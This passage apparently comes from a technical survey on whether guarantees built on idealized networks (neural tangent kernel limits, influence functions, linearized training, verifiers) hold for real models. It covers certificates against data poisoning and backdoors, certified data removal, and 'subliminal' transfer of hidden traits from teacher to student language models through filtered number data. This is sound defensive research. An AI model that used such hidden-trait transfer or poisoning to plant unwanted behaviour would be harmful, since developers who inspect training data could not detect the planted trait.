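The network has m hidden neurons, each aₛ is 1 or −1, and the weight vectors wₛ start as standard normal vectors. Suppose inputs have length 1 and training changes only the wₛ. Because of the factor 1/√m, moving one wₛ by a distance of 1/√m changes the output by at most 1/m. If all m weight vectors move that far in directions whose effects add up, the output can change by order 1, which is enough to fit a label of 1 or −1. With 10,000 neurons, each weight vector moves by 0.01 and changes the output by up to 0.0001.

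The kernel K of this network is x·x′ times the fraction of neurons that are active on both inputs, so it can change only if neurons switch on or off. A neuron whose weights move by at most 1/√m can switch for input x only if wₛ·x started within 1/√m of zero. The fraction of neurons that start this close is about 0.8/√m, which is 2.5% at width 1,024 and 0.08% at width one million. In the infinite-width limit, the fraction that switches is zero and K is constant.

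Training with a squared-error loss then becomes *kernel regression*. If the network's output starts at zero, its prediction after training is a weighted sum of the training labels:

f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ(x) yᵢ, with c(x) = (K_train + λI)⁻¹ K_x.

Here K_train is the table of kernel values between training inputs, K_x lists the kernel values between x and each training input, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights.

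The poisoning certificates mostly use the *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is zero once the output has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. In 2021 Chen and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide network trained with this loss, plus a penalty on its last layer's weights, gives the same predictions as a *support vector machine* (SVM) that uses the NTK:

f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C.

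The classifier sums the training labels, giving each a weight that depends on its example's similarity to x and on a number αᵢ. Training finds only the αᵢ, by solving a convex quadratic problem. The constant C limits the influence of any single example.

### The loss of feature learning

In this limit, each neuron's weights barely change during training, so theorists call it *lazy training*. The kernel depends on the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights, but not on the labels. If two networks share an architecture and starting distribution, and one is trained to tell cats from dogs and the other to tell indoor from outdoor photographs, both will use the same measure of similarity between photographs.

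Ordinary networks change their internal representations as they learn, but this feature learning disappears in the NTK limit. The limit therefore cannot represent a poisoning attack that works by distorting what the hidden layers respond to. It could also understate robustness, since a network that learns good features might resist attacks that succeed against the fixed kernel.

Infinite width alone does not prevent feature learning. Wang and colleagues credit Chizat and colleagues (2019) with recognising that lazy training comes from a choice of scaling. Suppose we divide the sum over neurons by m instead of √m and raise the learning rate to compensate. Moving one neuron a distance r changes the output by at most r/m, so moving all m neurons that far changes it by at most r. To fit a label of 1, the neurons have to move a distance of order 1, however wide the network is. Many of them switch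 on or off as a result, and the kernel changes during training.

Theorists call this *mean-field scaling*, and a related scheme for deep networks is the maximal update parametrization. Networks still learn features in these limits, but the kernel is no longer fixed, so the convex problem that the certificates against poisoning depend on can no longer replace training.

### QPCert

In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) used the equivalence with an SVM to build a certificate called QPCert. They applied it to graph neural networks, which classify each node of a graph from its own features and those of its neighbours. One of their datasets, Cora-ML, is a graph of scientific papers linked by citations, where 384 numbers summarise each paper's abstract. In a two-class version, the network learns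 from 10 labelled papers per class. The attacker can shift the features of certain nodes by a limited amount before training. In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker can also shift the features of the node that the network later classifies.

Finding the worst attack means solving one optimization problem inside another, since the attacker chooses the data and training then sets the weights. QPCert replaces the network with its SVM, which lets it replace the inner problem with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that the αᵢ satisfy exactly when they are optimal. Some of these are either/or conditions, which QPCert encodes with binary variables.

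The attacker's changes affect the SVM only through the kernel. QPCert computes a lower and an upper limit for every kernel value, then replaces each product of an αⱼ and an unknown kernel value with a new variable between the corresponding limits. If αⱼ is 0.05 and the kernel value lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the new variable lies between 0.04 and 0.06. This makes all constraints linear, so the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program that standard software can solve. With 20 labeled nodes, it has 541 variables, 40 of which can only be 0 or 1. The solver looks for the attack that pushes the SVM's output furthest towards the other class. If that attack leaves the sign unchanged, QPCert certifies the prediction.

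QPCert's limits on the kernel values are a sound relaxation. They let the imagined attacker choose each kernel value separately, although a real change to the data alters many of them together, so QPCert can fail to certify a robust prediction but never certifies a vulnerable one. When Gosch and colleagues searched for actual attacks on the SVM, they found that the certificate was tight for small changes and looser for large ones. Replacing the network with an SVM is a substitution, and QPCert's guarantee covers only the SVM.

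QPCert gave nontrivial guarantees even when the attacker could alter every labeled node. The graph networks also had higher certified accuracy than an MLP that ignores the links between papers. These results describe the infinite-width limit, because Gosch and colleagues trained SVMs rather than finite networks.

### How wide a network has to be

For finite networks, Gosch and colleagues state that the outputs of the network and the SVM differ by at most the order of

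ln h / √h,

where h is the width of the narrowest layer. This holds with a probability that approaches 1 as h grows. "Of the order of" means that the expression has to be multiplied by an unknown constant.

If the constant were 1, the bound would be about 0.22 at width 1,024. Reducing it to 0.01 would take a width of about 2 million. With 384 input features, a single hidden layer of that size has roughly 800 million weights, which would have to be trained on 20 labeled papers. Two such layers in a row would need more than 4 trillion weights between them.

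Whether an error of 0.22 matters depends on how far the outputs are from zero. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail for a rough comparison. An SVM's output is at most C times the sum of the absolute kernel values between the test node and the labeled nodes. For a standard graph convolutional network (GCN) with one hidden layer and features of length 1, the kernel values are at most 2. On the two-class version of Cora-ML, C was 0.075 and there were 20 labeled nodes, so the output is at most 3. On Citeseer, another citation graph, C was 0.0001 and there were 120 labeled nodes, so the score for each class is at most 0.024, about a ninth of the 0.22 error.

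Real margins are smaller than these ceilings because votes for different classes partly cancel. Attacks shrink the margins further, and the certificates require only that the worst-case output be above zero.

The constant is unlikely to be exactly 1, so the true error could be much smaller or larger than 0.22. An appendix by Sabanayagam and colleagues gives some idea of what the constant contains. Their bound grows with R^(3L+1), where L is the network's depth and R is the furthest the weights move during training. If R is 2, this factor is 16 for a depth of 1 and 8,192 for a depth of 4. The bound is also inversely proportional to C, so the small values of C that make an SVM robust also weaken the guarantee that a finite network behaves like it. Sabanayagam and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet compute the bound for a specific network, because researchers studying the NTK have rarely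 kept track of the constants.

If someone established a numerical bound e on the difference, it would be easy to extend the certificate by requiring the solver's worst-case output to exceed e instead of zero. But the bound would need to hold for every training set the attacker could create, not just the original one. With 20 binary labels there are about a million possible labelings, and the probability that the bound fails for any given labeling shrinks exponentially with width, so the bound could hold for all of them if the network were wide enough. Shifted features can take infinitely many values, so extending the bound to them would require a further argument.

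### Certificates against flipped labels

In *label poisoning*, the attacker changes labels and leaves the features alone. Sabanayagam and colleagues' certificate against this attack is exact for the infinite-width network: it always determines whether an attack exists. QPCert has to relax products of two continuous quantities, but a binary label is always 1 or −1, so linear constraints can represent its product with a continuous variable exactly.

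They used it to compare architectures. On the two-class version of Cora-ML, with one of the 20 labels flipped, certified accuracy was 79.1% for APPNP, 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for an MLP. Other architectures came first on other datasets.

These figures treat each test node separately, so the attacker can choose a different label to flip for each one. A real attacker has to poison the training set once for all of them. Sabanayagam and colleagues also calculated how many of 50 test predictions survive any single attack. With four of the 20 labels flipped, the separate certificates guaranteed none of the predictions, but the joint calculation guaranteed more than 40% for the architectures they compared. For the GCN, the share stayed at 43.6% when the number of flipped labels rose from four to five, which Sabanayagam and colleagues could not explain.

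Some of the rankings are uncertain even for infinitely wide networks. In the joint calculation with one label flipped, a simplified GCN without ReLU did 2.4 percentage points better than the GCN, but the standard deviations across random choices of training data were 5 to 6 points.

Testing the equivalence here would take little compute. An attacker who can flip up to two of 20 labels can produce 210 poisoned datasets. Researchers could train a finite network on each one, repeat this for several widths and random initializations, and count how often a certified prediction changes. The published results again describe only the infinite-width limit.

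### Scaling up to CIFAR-10

The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the number of labeled examples, which limits the exact certificate to a few hundred examples. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) found a much faster method. They proved that if C is small enough, every αᵢ equals C whatever the labels are. The prediction is then the sign of Σ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ), so there is no inner optimization problem to solve.

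The worst attack is now easy to find. Suppose five training examples contribute 4, 3, 2, 2 and −1 to the predicted class, for a total of 10. Flipping an example's label reverses the sign of its contribution. Flipping the label with the largest contribution lowers the total to 2, and flipping the next lowers it to −4, which changes the prediction. The certificate therefore guarantees the prediction against one flip.

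On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some correct predictions against up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. The previous approach, published by Levine and Feizi in 2021, could not certify any prediction beyond 500. It divides the training set into many parts, trains a classifier on each and predicts the class that gets the most votes. A flipped label affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. If 700 classifiers vote for one class and 300 for another, an attacker has to change about 200 votes to alter the result. This argument holds for any classifiers whose training is deterministic, so it applies directly to finite networks.

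The newer CIFAR-10 result uses an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, so its kernel is essentially the dot product of the input features. A separate, ordinary finite network had already learned those features from unlabeled images. In effect, the certificate covers a linear classifier on top of them.

For finite networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used a method that bounds every weight update an attacker could cause (Sosnin and colleagues, 2025). This method is a sound relaxation of training itself, but its bounds can become useless after a few steps. On CIFAR-10, it certified far fewer predictions than the infinite-width method. Mohgaonkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the looseness of the bounds. Part of it could also come from the models, since this method's certificate describes a finite layer trained for two passes through the data,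 while the infinite-width certificate describes an infinitely wide network.

### A proof that lazy training is fragile

Some proofs that networks are unsafe also assume infinite width or lazy training, and they need the same scrutiny. Wang and colleagues proved that an attacker can flip the prediction of the two-layer network above with a single small change to the input after training, without altering the training data. The proof covers every such network in which each neuron has moved at most a constant times 1/√m from its starting point, however the network was trained.

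The attack works because the output is small compared with its sensitivity to the input. Before training, the output is typically about 0.7, and its gradient with respect to the input has a length of about √(d/2), where d is the number of input dimensions. The function is close to linear over short distances, so a step of about 0.7/√(d/2), or 1/√d, is typically enough to bring the output to zero. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the step is about 3.6% of the length of the image vector. Lazy training moves the neurons too little to change this. Under the theorem's conditions, an attacker limited to steps close to this size can cause errors on at least 90% of inputs.

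The theorem also requires the width to lie between d^2.4 and C₄ exp(d^0.24), where the constant C₄ is unspecified. For MNIST, the minimum width is about 8.8 million neurons. If C₄ were 1, the maximum would be about 141, so no width would qualify. The input would need about 3 million dimensions, the size of a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, before any width did. A large C₄ would avoid this problem, but the theorem alone does not establish that it applies to any network of practical size. Because the maximum width is finite, the theorem also does not cover infinitely wide networks.

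The theorem mostly does not cover networks that learn features. Wang and colleagues extend it to networks whose weights are a positive multiple of a lazy network's weights, because this rescaling does not change the sign of the output. The proof no longer applies once training substantially changes the directions of the weight vectors. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under attack rose as they allowed the weights to move further from their starting point.

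Ordinary networks that learn features are still vulnerable to small changes in their inputs, and Wang and colleagues note that attacks of about this size work on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The theorem's conclusion is therefore often true of these networks, but the theorem cannot explain why. It also doesn't rule out a training method that makes networks robust, since such a method might work by moving the weights out of the lazy regime.

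In 2019 Gao and colleagues proved that adversarial training brings a wide network's error under attack close to that of the best network in the lazy regime. They assumed that this regime contains a robust network, but Wang and colleagues' result suggests that this assumption may be false. If even the best lazy network fails on most attacked inputs, getting close to its error does not guarantee safety.

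### Where linearized networks match real ones

Studies of ordinary accuracy provide some evidence about the size of the transfer gap. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) trained several finite image classifiers and compared each with its linearization around the starting weights.

They kept the CIFAR-10 images but replaced the labels with a series of artificial ones, based on patterns that are progressively harder for the network's kernel to learn. The real networks also took longer to learn the harder patterns. The linearized networks therefore predicted the order of difficulty correctly, but they greatly overestimated the real networks' accuracy on these tasks.

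In a second series of tasks, the correct label depended on which side of a plane the input lay. The plane's direction differed between tasks, and the kernel again predicted which directions would be easier. This time the real networks were much more accurate than the linearized ones, as earlier researchers had found on standard image recognition tasks. Which network is more accurate therefore depends on the task, so a linearized network's accuracy is not a safe lower limit on the real network's accuracy.

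Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues traced the difference to changes in the kernel during training. The kernel adapts to the training labels, which helps the network fit them quickly but sometimes makes it generalize worse. Earlier experiments had shown that linearizing the network later in training shrinks the gap considerably. This is some reason to expect better results from methods such as influence functions, which linearize around a trained network.

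These experiments measured accuracy on clean data, while a poisoning certificate concerns the worst training set an attacker can create. A kernel that changes with the labels could respond to poisoned labels in ways a fixed kernel does not, and the comparison on clean data would not reveal this.

### The case for using the kernel anyway

Researchers have good reasons to use the NTK. Before QPCert, no poisoning certificate for neural networks used knowledge of how the network trains. Earlier methods treated trained classifiers as black boxes and usually certified a modified system, such as a vote among many classifiers. The kernel also describes an architecture as a whole instead of one set of random starting weights, which helps in choosing between designs.

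Exact certificates make such comparisons fairer. In QPCert's results, the graph network without ReLU looked especially robust, but Gosch and colleagues suspected that their relaxation might be tighter for that network. Under the exact label-poisoning certificate, where differences in tightness can't explain the ranking, this network still ranked above the GCN on every dataset. The attacks were different, so this does not settle whether the advantage in QPCert's results was real, but it makes a real advantage more plausible.

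It is less clear whether the rankings hold for finite networks. The findings of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues are encouraging, because the linearized networks ranked tasks correctly for a given architecture even when their accuracy was far off. The certificates, however, rank architectures by their robustness to poisoning. Comparing finite networks under the same attacks would test those rankings directly.

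Developers can also avoid the transfer gap by deploying the SVM itself. The certificates apply to any SVM with a suitable kernel, so the certified and deployed models would be the same, apart from rounding. With 20 labeled papers, this takes little computation. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 remained competitive at the small values of C their method requires. The features would still come from an ordinary network. If that network was trained without labels, flipped labels cannot affect it. But an attacker who can alter its training images could change the features, and the label-poisoning certificate does not cover that attack.

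## Results that linearize training: data influence, data removal and trait transfer

Researchers also linearize training in networks of ordinary width. The neural tangent kernel linearizes around the random starting weights and relies on great width to keep training close to them. Other methods linearize around already trained weights to estimate the effect of a small further change, such as dropping one training example, deleting someone's data on request, or learning to imitate another model. In a network of ordinary width, nothing guarantees that this change stays small.

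### Influence functions

Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimize the average loss over N examples, and we want to know how the model would have turned out without the example z. The direct method is to retrain without z, but doing that for each of a million examples means a million training runs. An *influence function* estimates the result from the trained model alone:

θ₋z ≈ θ* + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

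Here ∇L(z, θ*) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that measures the curvature of the average loss in each direction. Removing z moves the weights towards values that fit z less well, and moves them further in directions where the average loss is flat. Multiplying the estimated change in the weights by the gradient of the loss on a test example predicts how the loss on that example would change.

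A model with a single weight learns the mean of ten numbers by minimizing half the squared error. If the mean is 5 and we drop the number 14, the new mean is 4, but the formula gives 4.1.

The derivation assumes that the training loss curves upwards in every direction, that it has a single optimum, and that training has reached it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions. The loss of a neural network typically has many optima, developers often stop training before reaching one, and the Hessian H may have no inverse. Practitioners therefore replace H with G + λI, where G is the *Gauss–Newton matrix*, an approximation to the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues. The positive damping constant λ makes the sum invertible.

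In 2020 Basu and colleagues compared such estimates with actual retraining, found a poor match in neural networks and called influence functions fragile. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources:

- Retraining starts from random weights and may reach a different optimum, while the formula describes a small move from the trained weights (the warm-start gap).
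- Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights (the proximity gap).
- If training stopped early, further training changes the weights whichever example is missing (the non-convergence gap).
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line (linearization error).
- Software only approximates the inverse matrix (solver error).

Bae and colleagues measured each source by how far it moved the network's outputs. In neural networks the first three dominated, and the last two were mostly at least ten times smaller. The straight-line approximation was therefore fairly accurate, but it approximated something other than retraining. Bae and colleagues named that quantity the *proximal Bregman response*. It is the set of weights θ that minimizes

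(1/N) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where θˢ are the trained weights, converged or not, and ε is 1/N for the removal of one example. D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new predictions are from the old ones. For half the squared error, it is half the squared difference between the two predictions, and the true labels cancel out. The formula thus describes a network that unlearns z while keeping its predictions on the training data, and its weights, close to what they were. Retraining imposes neither restriction.

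On MNIST, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples, one at a time, and correlated the predicted change in test loss with the change under three procedures:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
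| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 examples, chance often produces correlations of up to about 0.4 in either direction, so the first two columns contain little evidence of a relationship. The MLP's −0.55 probably reflects a few extreme examples, since its rank correlation was 0.01. The correlations in the last column are far stronger, although LeNet's rank correlation was only 0.52.

### Uses of the proximal Bregman response

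Bae and colleagues argue that most uses of influence functions do not require exact retraining. Someone looking for mislabeled examples needs a ranked list to check by hand, which the proximal Bregman response can provide. They also argue that this response can be a better quantity than the result of retraining when the original training stopped early, because retraining mixes the effect of removing z with the effect of training for longer.

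An influence estimate is a poor basis for claiming that a model would have been safe without certain documents. The claim is about how the model would turn out if retrained without them, so only retraining can confirm it. Such claims also tend to involve many documents, and in Bae and colleagues' experiments the linearization error rose sharply as they removed more examples.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the proximal Bregman response as its target for language models. The main obstacle at that scale is the size of G. For one layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the relevant block of G has about 280 trillion entries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual remedy in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which is to ignore interactions between layers and replace each block with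 two smaller matrices. For the example layer, these have about 34 million entries in total. A 2025 method called ASTRA uses a version of this approximation as the starting point for a more accurate iterative calculation. But better calculation mainly reduces the solver error, which was already a minor part of the difference from retraining in Bae and colleagues' small networks.

Barez and colleagues also derive the damped Gauss–Newton formula as the exact derivative of the proximal Bregman response at ε = 0. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses the formula to weight data for steering a model's activations, likewise treats it as exact for a different object. The formula is exact only for an infinitesimal change in an example's weight. Removing the example is a finite change, so some linearization error remains.

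Other recent work changes what is estimated. Two training runs on the same data give different models, so there is no single "model without z". Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how the distribution of outputs across runs depends on the data. Kowal and colleagues (2026) trace concepts inside the model, rather than outputs, to training examples. According to Barez and colleagues, randomness between runs and approximation errors that build up over training remain unsolved problems.

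### Certified removal from linear models

A similar formula can support a proof when the model is simple enough. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, considered requests to delete personal data from a trained model. Let A be a randomized training algorithm, D the training data and M a procedure that removes the example x from the trained model. M achieves *ε-certified removal* if, for every set T of possible models,

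e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D without x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε.

In other words, every outcome is almost equally likely whether the developer removed x after training or never trained on it. This ε is unrelated to the one in the previous formula. With ε = 0.1, an attacker who starts with even odds on whether x was in the original training data can become at most 52.5% confident by inspecting the model.

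Guo and colleagues' method takes one step from the trained weights w*:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ,

where H is the Hessian of the total loss on the remaining data and Δ is the deleted example's contribution to the gradient. The step is nearly the same as an influence function's, except that H leaves out the deleted example. For the mean of ten numbers, H is 9 and Δ is −9, so the new weight is exactly 4. The step is exact for least-squares regression in general, because the loss is quadratic.

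With other losses, the gradient at w⁻ is not quite zero, and what remains could give the deleted example away. Guo and colleagues proved that for a linear model with a suitable convex loss and a penalty on large weights, its length is at most

4γC² / (λ²(n − 1)),

where n is the number of training examples, λ is the strength of the penalty, C is the largest possible gradient of the loss on one example, and γ limits how quickly the loss's curvature can change. For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, C is 1 and γ is 1/4. With 60,001 examples, the bound is about 0.17 if λ is 0.01 and about 17 if λ is 0.001. Guo and colleagues also give a bound computed from the actual data, which is much tighter in practice.

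However, even a small error can reveal that a deleted example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a model with one weight per training example, where each weight is zero unless its example was in the data, so a removal method that leaves the weight tiny but not zero fails to hide the example. They therefore add a random linear term to the loss during training, large enough to hide any remaining gradient within the bound. Errors from successive deletions add up, so a fixed amount of noise covers a limited number of deletions before the developer has to retrain.

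In effect, Guo and colleagues bound the transfer gap between the one-step update and real retraining, then add noise to mask it. The certificate covers the deployed model if that model is a linear classifier, apart from rounding.

### Data left in the feature extractor

The proof assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have. Developers can still use the method on a network's last layer. They freeze the rest of the network, use it to turn each image into a vector, and train a linear classifier on those vectors. The theorem then applies to the classifier.

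The theorem takes the vectors as given. Suppose a company trained the extractor on its users' photographs and one user asks for deletion. The certificate compares the updated classifier with one retrained without the photograph, but both use an extractor that was trained on it. The user presumably wants a comparison with a network trained entirely without the photograph. If the extractor has 10 million weights and the classifier has 5,000, the certificate covers only the 5,000 and sets no limit on what an attacker could learn from the rest.

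Training the extractor without labels, which protects it from flipped labels, doesn't help here because the extractor still learns from the image.

Guo and colleagues require that the extractor's training data be public or that its training satisfy *differential privacy*, which means that adding or removing any single example changes the probability of every training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. A model trained this way needs no separate removal step, because it never depended much on any one example. The extractor's ε adds to the classifier's, so with ε = 1 for the extractor and 0.1 for the classifier, the attacker's maximum confidence rises from 52.5% to 75%. Guo and colleagues note that most differentially private models lose significant accuracy even when ε is large.

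### The theorem on subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's traits from data unrelated to those traits, which they called *subliminal learning*. In their main experiment, a *teacher* model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a *student* model on the rest. The student then also preferred owls. This matters for safety because a developer could inspect every training example and still pass on an unwanted trait.

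Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher takes one sufficiently small gradient step on some loss, such as one that rewards a preference for owls. If the student then takes a small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, the student's weights do not move against the teacher's change.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the argument. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights and J the matrix of derivatives of the imitated outputs with respect to the weights. To first order, the teacher's outputs change by JΔ, and the student's step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

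Δ·(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²,

which cannot be negative. Because Δ points in a direction that lowers the teacher's loss, the student's step lowers it too, unless JΔ is zero.

A model with two weights can show the effect. Let w₁ measure the liking for owls, let the imitated output be w₁ + w₂, and let both weights start at 0. The teacher raises w₁ to 0.1, so its output rises to 0.1. A student that matches this output by gradient descent raises both weights to 0.05 and acquires half the teacher's liking. A student whose output is w₂ − w₁ would reach 0.1 by raising w₂ to 0.05 and lowering w₁ to −0.05, so it would end up disliking owls. In a real network the derivatives depend on the weights, so a student that starts from different weights may also respond differently.

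The theorem does not quantify how much of the trait transfers, and it does not cover a second step. Its condition for transfer is sufficient but not necessary, so it does not show that a student built on a different model is safe.

### Tests over many steps

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the first-order account on a small image classifier with ten outputs for the MNIST digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student had the same starting weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on random noise. Without training on any digit images, the student classified 55% of test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

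At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would have improved digit classification. The cosine similarity between the two was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075. When they removed the part of every update that overlapped with the digit gradient, the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. The small overlap therefore caused nearly all of the transfer.

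This supports a first-order explanation with gradients recomputed at every step, but it does not validate the theorem's single linearization around the starting weights. Zhang and Chen found a limit to that linearization in similar experiments. As they increased the teacher's learning rate, the student's accuracy first rose with the teacher's and then fell. They attribute the fall to the teacher having moved too far from the shared starting point.

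In another experiment, Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to swap the labels of trousers and sandals, and a student to imitate only the teacher's outputs on digits. For a classical network with four hidden neurons, a first-order calculation showed about 11% of the relevant weight change to be recoverable, but the student swapped labels at 41% of the teacher's rate. Both figures were close to zero for two convolutional networks. The calculation ranked the architectures correctly, but a developer would have been wrong to treat it as a limit on how much of the behaviour transferred.

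Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, extended the derivation to a teacher that takes many steps. Their formula contains one term that always favours transfer and two others that come from changes in the gradients over time and from other training examples. They argue but do not prove that these two average out like noise. In their MNIST experiment, a student with the teacher's starting weights reached 75% accuracy and one with different starting weights reached 9.5%. They concluded that shared initialization is a strict prerequisite for transfer.

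### Full fine-tuning in language models

The language-model experiments match the theorem less closely. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned their open models with LoRA, which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small correction to each. The theorem's step is closer to full fine-tuning, which updates every weight.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the number experiments with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. Transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the surrounding text. One Qwen student, fine-tuned with the model's default system prompt, named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50% of answers under that prompt and in 13% under an empty one. The rate before fine-tuning was 9%.

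Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found trait transfer only with LoRA, and only when they used Adam, an optimizer that rescales the update for each weight. Plain gradient descent failed, which they attribute to a few LoRA weights whose very large gradients drown out the signal.

These failures are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a direction but no minimum size. But they weaken it as an explanation of what happens in language models. Also, in most of these experiments the teacher was the original model prompted with an instruction such as "You love cats". Its weights had not changed, so the theorem did not apply.

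Blank and colleagues' own explanation is based on activations. The instruction shifts the teacher's residual stream in a roughly constant direction, and fine-tuning teaches the student a similar shift. When they removed this direction while the teacher was generating numbers, nearly all the transfer disappeared. Removing the corresponding direction from a trained student eliminated more than half of the trait.

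In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent in Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model. Plain gradient descent needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. Their teachers had acquired the preference through fine-tuning, as the theorem requires. The earlier failures may therefore reflect model size, the type of teacher or the training settings, and nobody has yet separated these explanations.

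### Different base models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialized models, and several researchers have taken this as given and tried to explain it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), for example, describes the teacher as essentially a random network whose outputs only a student with the same structure can trace back to the trait. Blank and colleagues point out that different models represent the same concept in different directions. In their tests, adding OLMo's trait directions to its activations made OLMo worse at predicting number sequences from a Qwen model with the same trait.

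Tang and colleagues tested the claim more systematically and found transfer in every condition. They fine-tuned students on numbers from a biased teacher and counted how often a student became more likely to name the target animal than every control student. When teacher and student came from the same pretrained Pythia, 97% of runs met this criterion, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among those students. When teacher and student differed in both random starting weights and training data order, 19% of runs met it, with a median increase of 0.8 points and a maximum of 61. Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures.

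Only the pairs from the same pretrained model meet the theorem's condition. Two models that began pretraining with identical random weights but saw the data in a different order have different weights by the time the student starts to imitate the teacher. For those pairs, the rate was 47% and the median increase was 6 points. Some Pythia models released as having different starting weights actually had the same ones, so Tang and colleagues retrained two of them for a fair comparison.

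Part of the signal seems to lie in how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%. In earlier experiments on larger, instruction-tuned models, however, shuffling the numbers largely eliminated the effect. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

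In a second set of experiments, closer to how developers now train models, the student writes its own text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the preference transferred more strongly from the different model's teacher than from a teacher built on the student's own base model. The transfer is less hidden here, because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names even when the text mentions no animals. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the comparison eliminated almost all the transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

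## Verification of altered networks and idealized arithmetic

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove a property of a trained network's outputs. Most verifiers use sound relaxation, so their certificates hold for the network they analyse. That network can differ from the deployed one because researchers sometimes alter an architecture to make it easier to verify, and because verifiers usually model exact arithmetic while the deployed network rounds.

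### Linear bound propagation

Robustness verification asks whether any small change to an input can alter the network's answer. Let x₀ be an input that the network classifies correctly, and let m(x) be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The verifier has to show that

m(x) > 0 for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest change an attacker can make. Finding the exact minimum of m is NP-hard even for simple ReLU networks, so exact methods can take exponentially long. Most verifiers compute a lower bound on m instead. A positive bound certifies the prediction, while a negative one may simply be loose.

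*Linear bound propagation* finds such a bound by enclosing every nonlinear step between two linear functions, like the two lines around a ReLU. It works backwards from the output, replacing each quantity with a linear bound in terms of the layer before it, until only the input remains. The result is a linear function a·x + b that never exceeds m(x) within the permitted region, and its minimum is easy to calculate. Suppose a is (2, −1), a·x₀ + b is 0.6, and the attacker can change each of the two inputs by at most 0.1. The minimum is then 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the prediction is safe.

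Repeating this for different values of ε gives the largest radius the verifier can certify. The network's true radius is at least this large, and any successful attack gives an upper limit on it.

Transformers are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, published the first verifier that could handle this. If x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives

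xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y,

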